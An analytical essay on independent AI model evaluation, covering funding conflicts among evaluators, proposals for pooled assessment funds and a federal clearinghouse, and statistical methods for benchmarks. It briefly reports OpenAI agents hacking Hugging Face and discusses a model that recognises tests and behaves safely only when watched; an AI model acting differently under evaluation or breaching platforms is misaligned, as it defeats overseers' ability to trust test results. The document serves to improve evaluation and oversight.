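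A developer could close much of this gap with little effort by giving evaluators a day or two to rerun attacks that worked before on the final version, safeguards included. That would be more useful to a small university team than a large collection of internal documents, and it would need little extra secrecy because the model would be about to go on sale.

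## Whether academics are independent, and who pays them

A tenured professor who embarrasses an AI company keeps the same job and salary, which is the best reason to expect academics to be independent. But a research group also needs computing power, access to models and money for students, and AI companies often supply some of these.

### Money, jobs and access

Companies support academics through research grants, consulting fees, free computing credits and shares. A grant mainly gives the researcher a reason to want another grant. Shares create a stronger conflict, because a damaging report could cost the researcher money. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their equity. A new professor or auditor may therefore still own part of a former employer.

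Hidden funding is worse than disclosed funding because nobody can allow for it. In November 2024 the non-profit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The next month it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from announcing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians had not known. The problems may have been good, but people who compared OpenAI's score with its rivals' scores did not know about its funding and access, which they needed to judge the comparison.

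Jobs create ties between academics and AI companies even where a company has paid nothing. A supervisor may worry that publicly attacking a developer will hurt students who hope to work there. Some professors also hold posts at AI companies. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who advises UK AISI's Alignment Project, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He therefore could not serve as an independent assessor of an OpenAI model, although the tie is public and a director who understands safety research may well make OpenAI more careful.

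Academics who refuse an AI company's money and job offers still need access to its models, even if they have public funding such as UK AISI's grants. A professor who loses a grant can apply to another funder, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model.

### The gap in computing, staff and data

Companies overtook universities in AI research well before the current generation of models. The figures below come from Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*.

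| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI PhD graduates who went to industry | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks in which industry had a part | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Life science companies recruited only 30 to 40 per cent of new PhDs in their field over the same period. The number of AI academics moving from American computer science departments to companies rose eightfold after 2006. In 2021 industry's image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Canada's national computing service could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for the processors used to train models. These figures show how the gap between industry and academia opened, but they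 are too old to show how wide it is in 2026.

Companies also have data that no university can collect. The most useful to evaluators is probably the record of what people ask chatbots to do, which would help them judge whether a test resembles real use.

Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the gap matters less for evaluation than these figures suggest. But evaluation is becoming expensive too. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits. TRAILS, the institute run by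 four American universities, had slightly more than that to divide among its five new projects that summer.

Governments have tried to close the gap with public computing. In January 2023, an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, partly with donations from the companies themselves. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects including safety and evaluation. In Britain, the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has more than 5,000 Nvidia processors.

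Academics can use machines like Isambard-AI to study models whose weights anyone can download, without relying on company credits. These machines help much less with closed models, which run on computers that the developer controls or rents. To test closed models, academics have to pay usage fees or get free credits from the company whose models they are testing.

### Influence without censorship

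In 2021 Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that technology companies can shape academic research without suppressing any of it. As Adan and colleagues summarise her argument, researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. Suppose a doctoral student has free credits for one developer's models until June. Without being asked, the student will tend to choose questions that can be studied with those credits, and may wait until the company has renewed them before starting a study that would annoy it.

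The argument is plausible but hard to test, because the main effect would be papers that nobody wrote. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues examined, researchers who relied on providers' credits had less independence. This does not settle the argument, because the study measured what researchers were able to do, not whether they had softened or dropped findings.

Other studies offer indirect evidence. Brookings cites research which found that AI specialists in the private sector concentrate on methods that need a great deal of data and computing, and neglect ethical questions and fields such as health care. This shows that companies' own staff choose different subjects from academics, but not that company money changes what academics choose. The evidence is better in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*,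 found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. The standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. AI evaluation has no comparable review, although someone could attempt one by comparing evaluators' findings about the same model.

Researchers sometimes criticise an industry that funds them. The Brookings article argues that industry has too much influence over AI research, and it discloses that Accenture, Microsoft and IBM give grants to FutureTech, an MIT research project. But criticising an industry is easier than publishing a bad result about a funder's newest product.

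The most direct evidence for Whittaker's mechanism comes from outside universities, in METR's descriptions of its own work.

### METR's disclosures

METR has cut most of its financial ties to developers. METR says that donors pay for its work and that it refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office and receives funding from UK AISI. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it would not have to close if it angered one company.

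METR has other ties to AI companies. It uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies whose models it studies. NPR found that METR had also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

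A footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains how the need for good relations with the four participating companies affected the work. The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but any of them could have left partway through without METR telling the public. They could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging these redactions, and told readers about one only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

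The Hugging Face investigation involved similar compromises. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. METR knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. That is a respectable concern, since investigators need companies to give them access. But any softening has the same effect on readers, whether METR did it to protect future investigations or to protect itself.

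METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and its November work on Anthropic gives some reason to believe it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, many of which he agreed with. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he also conceded the company's heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check. Because Anthropic largely accepts METR's finding, it is weaker evidence of independence than METR's doubts about whether the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

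A university group that wanted access to the next model would face the same pressures. It would probably have far smaller reserves than METR, and only its professor would have tenure.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

The consulting firm Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. If the evaluators reported that those tools were unsafe, they would hurt another part of their own firm.

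The companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions. Accenture may keep the two teams apart, as large consulting firms often do, but the public cannot know how well. Since the Enron scandal, American law has barred auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. No such rule covers AI evaluators. A typical university group is more independent in this respect because it has no sales business that depends on the model.

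Few evaluators have no ties to AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they have "probably" crossed paths with company staff during their careers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says the field has only a few dozen organisations. Anka Reuel argues that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models.

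Academics outside computer science may be the easiest independent experts to find. A professor of machine learning has very likely taught, worked with or worked for people at the big developers, which is less likely for a virologist or a specialist in power grids. But academics from other fields would need help from someone who knows how to run the tests.

Researchers funded by philanthropy aren't free of ties either. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. A funder that large could influence which subjects an organisation studies, much as Whittaker describes, even if it has no stake in the results. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose close relationships that might create a conflict, which helps it manage personal ties but doesn't make recipients less dependent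 on its money.

### What universities reward

Even an academic with no ties to developers may have little reason to maintain a benchmark. Universities promote people mainly for new papers and grants. A researcher who invents a benchmark gets a publication and, if it is widely used, thousands of citations. Governments need someone to keep running the same benchmark on new models, fix broken questions and replace leaked ones, but a researcher who does this gets much less credit.

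The pressure to publish something new can also distort results. A surprising failure in a famous model is easier to publish than a careful finding that nothing has changed, so academics have a motive to look for alarming behaviour and to stop once they find it. Specialist evaluators have this motive too, but a team that has promised a company or government a report on every model also has to write up the dull results.

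Short grants make matters worse. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on time-limited resources, and none documented all three of dedicated computing, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's government institute had the team and the mandate, but no documented dedicated computing. Wealthier universities have more equipment but also struggle to keep evaluation teams together, because the doctoral student who built the test usually graduates and leaves. Adan and colleagues also doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would meet all the minimum conditions in AEF-1.

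Standards committees offer academics even less. The work takes years of meetings and produces a document that rarely counts as a publication. A company can send an employee whose job is to attend, while a professor has to give up research time and perhaps find the travel money. Committees can therefore fill up with industry representatives even when anyone may join. University departments could fix part of this by counting standards work towards promotion, and funders could pay for permanent engineers to maintain tests, both without needing a developer's permission.

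### A pooled fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Their model is the German TÜV inspection system, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect boilers. The fund would work as follows:

1. Each company contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05 per cent, which at the time meant about $10 million to $50 million per company. Philanthropists could add to this.
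2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund sets rules on who can be an assessor and which methods are acceptable. It then chooses and pays the assessors.
4. Assessors who work with a single company move on after a set period. They also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The fund would stop a developer from paying its own assessor or picking a lenient one. An assessor who wrote a harsh report about Google could still get work from the fund the following year. But the companies would still supply most of the money, and unless a law required them to contribute, they could stop if they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recruit the first members and provide the first money. This is practical, but it is a poor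 start for a fund that needs to look independent.

Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a pooled fund cannot compel a company to provide it. METR already takes no payment from companies, and it still made concessions to keep its access. Pooling the money also would not deal with old shareholdings or future job offers, which Koivula and Tlaie want to address through rules across the profession.

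A university could apply if it had a record of red teaming and strong internal security. Some computer science groups have done red teaming, but few have strong internal security. Academics would also help write the eligibility rules. Regular contracts from a fund could pay for permanent staff to do repeated testing, which ordinary research grants rarely cover.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new federal body that would assign an auditor to each audit of a company. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee their work, and collect fees from companies that opt in. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh published the proposal on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House Accord left companies to hire their own external auditors.

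Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial auditing, where a board under government oversight accredits the auditors of public companies. Their plan goes further, because public companies still choose their own auditors. Under the clearinghouse, a developer could not choose a friendly firm, and an auditor would not have to please one client to win its next contract. Before assigning an auditor, the clearinghouse could also check for shares in the developer, recent jobs there and commercial partnerships with it. If Accenture were accredited, for example, the clearinghouse could assign it to a company whose products it does not promote.

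Such matching needs a fairly large pool of auditors. There are a few dozen auditing organisations in the world, and far fewer can test for biological weapons, so the clearinghouse might find only one or two qualified auditors for a particular job. The plan therefore includes steady funding to attract new auditors.

The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, and one that disliked its auditor could leave, unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to take part. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and they give this as a reason to have private auditors do the testing. But the same influence could affect the clearinghouse, which would approve auditors and assign them to developers. The White House's treatment of CAISI in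 2026 makes this a realistic concern.

| Source of conflict | Pooled fund | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays its own assessor | Removes it | Removes it |
| Developer chooses its own assessor | Removes it | Removes it for companies that opt in |
| Assessor owns shares or wants a job at the company | Leaves it, unless the eligibility rules forbid it | Could reduce it when assigning audits |
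| Assessor needs the company's goodwill for access | Mostly leaves it | Reduces it, but the company can still leave the scheme |
| Politicians put pressure on whoever appoints assessors | Little risk | Adds a risk |

The clearinghouse proposal is aimed mainly at auditing firms, and a university laboratory could take part only if it met the accreditation standards. Those standards might resemble the European code of practice, which accepts outside evaluators with academic or professional expertise but requires strict security and confidentiality, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Under similar wording, a university laboratory would meet the expertise requirement but would have difficulty meeting the security requirement.

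A university that wanted to audit AI systems could set up a separate secure unit with permanent staff, as MIT has done for defence work at Lincoln Laboratory. The staff would probably not have tenure, and they would be paid from audit fees and sign confidentiality agreements. They would be better auditors than a professor with two students, but they would give up much of the independence that made a university attractive as an auditor.

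## Whether academic methods make the tests better

University researchers can improve tests that others own, run and fund, because a good method works for anyone who uses it. These methods come mainly from measurement science, the study of how to measure things and how far to trust the results. Psychologists developed much of it to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and personality. A model's "safety" or "ability to help with weapons" can't be observed directly either.

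### From an idea to a score

Every benchmark turns a concept into a score through a series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the score misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates the steps with GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark. Its creators wanted to measure multi-step reasoning, so they used word problems in school arithmetic and counted exact matches with the correct answers. When other researchers gave models new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because the original problems had been in the models' training data. The benchmark still measures school arithmetic fairly well, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

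Measurement science offers methods for each step of designing a test. Designers first define what they are measuring precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a task belongs in the test. They then sample tasks from the whole range they care about instead of using whatever data are available. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that passes it may still fail at calculations with harder numbers. Next, they estimate the error, meaning how much the score might change with different tasks or another run. Finally, they check the score against behaviour in use, such as whether models that do well on medical exam questions also help doctors in practice.

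According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more justification it needs. A score on textbook algebra questions needs little support as evidence about textbook algebra, but a lot more as evidence about mathematical reasoning. Safety claims usually go furthest beyond the measurement, because testers cannot let a model help someone build a weapon to find out whether it can.

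### What a chemistry benchmark can show

In October 2026 the American company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the US testing body, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it; they generally got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67 per cent.

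Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study uplift, meaning how much extra help a novice could get from a model. But if the score is simply the share of correct answers, it measures what the model knows about sensitive chemistry. A novice might not know which question to ask, might misunderstand a correct answer, or might fail at the laboratory bench. A search engine might also have supplied the same answer. Officials can therefore conclude from a score of 67 per cent that a model knows a good deal, but not how dangerous it is in a novice's hands. The uplift studies covered by NIST's November draft are better suited to measuring uplift.

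Accuracy scores can also mix a model's knowledge with its caution. FedScoop reported that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. This finding concerns their willingness to help, which needs its own score. If scorers count a refusal as a wrong answer, a cautious model that knows a lot of chemistry will look ignorant. SecureBio had this problem when GPT-5.5 refused many of its protein design tasks.

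Two old checks from psychology would show how much DualChem adds. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both to 56 AI benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, is whether a test's results agree with other measures of the same quality. DualChem should therefore rank models in roughly the same order as a study in which novices attempt harmless stand-in experiments. The second, discriminant validity, is whether the results differ from measures of other qualities. If DualChem ranked models exactly as an ordinary chemistry exam does, it would add little information about danger. University researchers could easily run the second check if Scale shared the scores, but the first would need volunteers, a laboratory and ethics approval.

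### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers follow this kind of advice. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded how each paper defined the quality it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

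| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost every paper Bean and colleagues reviewed had a weakness. When a paper defined what it was measuring, the definition was contested nearly half the time. This was common in alignment benchmarks, where people disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Two testers could then both measure harmlessness carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

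The weakest area, and the one that matters most to governments, was whether a high score predicts anything outside the test. Most of these benchmarks came with no direct evidence that it does. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. Another 119 used a benchmark that was realistic in itself, and 308 did neither.

These figures are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That moderate agreement is enough to establish that statistical testing is rare, but not to make the exact figures reliable.

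The review complicates the case for universities to lead. About half of the papers (230) had only academic authors, another 186 had authors from both universities and companies, and 33 had only company authors. Academics therefore helped create roughly nine out of ten of these flawed benchmarks, which passed peer review at the field's best conferences.

The review does not show that companies or governments do better. It covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and its main results do not compare the defects of academic and industry papers. University researchers also did most of the work of finding the faults. The evidence supports giving a role to people trained in measurement, but they are a small minority of the academics who write benchmarks. A testing body that recruited a machine learning professor for rigour could easily get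 someone who has never calculated an error bar for a benchmark.

### Who reports on social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, provide evidence more favourable to outsiders. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A vague statement that the developer had checked for bias earned 1, a benchmark result with little explanation earned 2, and an evaluation described in enough detail for readers to understand it earned 3.

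Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. The difference held in all seven subjects, but part of it probably comes from the method. A developer's report scored 0 on every subject it left out, whereas the researchers found third-party studies by searching for the subjects being scored. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards from third parties, but their developer material included blog posts and press releases. The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, not whether the test was sound. Bean's review shows that a published paper can describe a weak benchmark in detail.

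The study is more convincing on which subjects developers neglect. Reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined over time. In one of ten interviews with model developers' staff, a company employee said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. British ministers have also removed bias from UK AISI's remit, so academics and non-profits may be the main groups still testing for it. But they cannot measure everything from outside. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders had almost nothing to add because the companies hold the information.

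Neither review compares how academic, government and company testers perform on the same model. Reuel and colleagues left out the joint evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The two reviews therefore provide little evidence on whether a university would have tested a model such as Mythos better than UK AISI did.

### When a seven-point gap means nothing

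The missing statistics that Bean's review found matter because differences between models are often small. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool, and the first solves 62 per cent and the second 55 per cent. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the first model is better, or more dangerous if the tasks are cyberattacks.

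Each score has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n):

- For the first model, √(0.62 × 0.38/100) is about 0.049, or 4.9 points.
- For the second, √(0.55 × 0.45/100) is about 0.050, or 5.0 points.
- For the gap between them, √(0.049² + 0.050²) is about 0.07, or 7 points.

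The gap is therefore about as large as its standard error. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is nearly 14 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 points in the second model's favour to 21 points in the first's, so chance could easily explain the result.

Adding tasks helps slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. With about 380 tasks per model, a measured gap of 7 points would be right at the threshold for statistical significance. If the true gap were 7 points, about half of such tests would still miss it because of chance variation in the sample. Testers would need about 770 tasks per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis, and they do it before the test.

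It is often cheaper to give both models the same tasks. Suppose that the results on 100 shared tasks look like this:

| | Second model succeeds | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model succeeds | 50 | 12 |
| First model fails | 5 | 33 |

The scores are still 62 and 55 per cent, but the models differ on only 17 tasks. The 83 tasks on which they agree cannot explain the gap, so the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks matters less. The standard error becomes √((0.17 − 0.07²)/100), or about 4 points. The gap is still not significant, but if the pattern held, it would reach the threshold of significance with about 130 shared tasks, instead of 380 separate ones for each model. This reduction depends on the same tasks being hard for both models. If the models' results were independent, sharing the tasks would not reduce the number needed.

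The larger and more realistic tests have far fewer attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. This is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work, but UK AISI mainly wanted to know whether the model could complete it at all, and one success is enough to show that. The statistical precision a test needs depends on the claim being made, so requiring hundreds of attempts in every test would waste a lot of money.

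### From research papers to official guidance

NIST has started to use this kind of reasoning in its publications. Its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, explains that one score can be used to estimate two quantities. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, which is what the worked example estimates. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a larger error because it has to allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on other questions of the same kind.

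NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, a technique common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. NIST applied it to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave more precise results than ordinary averages, though it required more assumptions. On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Test designers who rely on human judgement to order questions from easy to hard may therefore get the order wrong.

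The technique can also distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in an average score. A group of models scored about 83 per cent both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. A model tended to get the same result each time it answered the same table question, but was more likely to succeed on one attempt at a fallacy question and fail on the next. Developers can find and fix a safeguard's failures more easily if it always fails on the same requests than if it fails unpredictably.

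Princeton researchers made a similar argument about AI agents in their comments on NIST's other 2026 document, AI 800-2, a draft on running benchmark tests. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They therefore asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft already tells evaluators to define their objectives, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims, but it treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

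The international network of testing bodies settled on similar principles. In February 2026 its members listed eight points of agreement, according to the AI Security Institute:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match prompts and settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its normal performance.
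- They should check quality during both design and analysis, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these. The members did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Officials need such a theory to treat scores on a benchmark such as DualChem as evidence of danger.

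The network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is more specific and contains the clearest evidence of academic influence. Seven of its steps for defining and justifying a measurement come from the checklist in Bean's review, four of them word for word and three with small changes. The guidance also recommends power analysis and lists the review in its bibliography.

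Academics got this wording into an official document of nine countries and the European Union without formal authority over it, though they were well connected. Chris Summerfield, UK AISI's research director, co-wrote the review, as did Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi, the Oxford researchers who received one of UK AISI's systemic safety grants. A professor without such connections might have had less success sending the same checklist to NIST.

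Construct validity began in universities, where the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955, decades before anyone applied it to language models. The guidance's advice on drawing out a model's full ability, however, comes largely from UK AISI, and its advice on reading transcripts comes from the British and American institutes together with researchers at Princeton and elsewhere. Evan Miller of Anthropic made the case for error bars and shared tasks in a 2024 paper. Of the 27 works in the network's bibliography, about a quarter have a first author at a university, and government bodies produced nearly half. Academic methods have clearly influenced the guidance, but testing bodies can now use many of them without academics' help.

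It is harder to show that the tests have improved as a result. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, lists basic open problems, including how well tests before release predict a model's usefulness, risks and effects afterwards. Clear definitions and error bars make it easier to see what a test has measured, but they do not necessarily make it better at predicting harm.

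### What better methods cannot fix

The network's guidance covers only the simpler tests, which are existing evaluations that software can score automatically. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. The network also left most of the problems specific to agents to other publications, although it says that many of the guidance's practices apply to agents. Zero Energy, the Mythos attacks and the search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards therefore fall wholly or partly outside the guidance. Automatic scoring can also lead designers to measure whatever software can mark. In Bean's review, 81 per cent of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match.

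Careful methods also take time, and models quickly become too good for the tests. Evaluators call a benchmark "saturated" when the best models all score too highly to be told apart. In about a year, models went from solving none of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them. A team that spent that year choosing a representative sample and checking it against real attacks might have finished just as the puzzles became too easy. Bean's own review, published in November 2025, covered papers only up to 2024.

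Some methods reduce the delay. A small, well-chosen set of tasks can be more valid than a large, carelessly chosen one, and costs less to run. Designers can also write a program that generates new tasks, or keep questions secret so that models cannot memorise them, although a secret test can still become too easy. NIST withholds its new testing platform's data from developers, but the platform will at first focus on models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

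A model that recognises a test causes a more serious problem, because larger samples do not help. Suppose that a model refuses dangerous requests whenever it detects an evaluation, but often complies in normal use. It would appear safe in a test with 100 tasks, and a test with 10,000 tasks would give the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error. Statistical methods deal with random variation, but this error consistently makes the model look safer than it is.

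The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any case where a model mentions that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the results. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this. Testers could learn more from an ordinary experiment in which they give a model the same requests with and without an obvious sign of testing, such as an invented company name, and compare its behaviour. This would show the effect of only the signs they thought of. To look for recognition inside the model, they would need the deeper access that developers rarely grant to universities.

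Finally, a measurement specialist cannot judge the content of every test. Universities can supply many of the chemists and biologists needed to do so, but some of the knowledge is classified, and some of the rest is dangerous to publish. Outsiders cannot check secret questions, but an agency such as the NSA could still complete a checklist such as Bean's and publish its responses. It could also let a few statisticians with security clearances inspect the questions. These steps would expose some of the most common faults that Bean's review found, including missing definitions and error bars, though they would give the public less evidence than an open test does.
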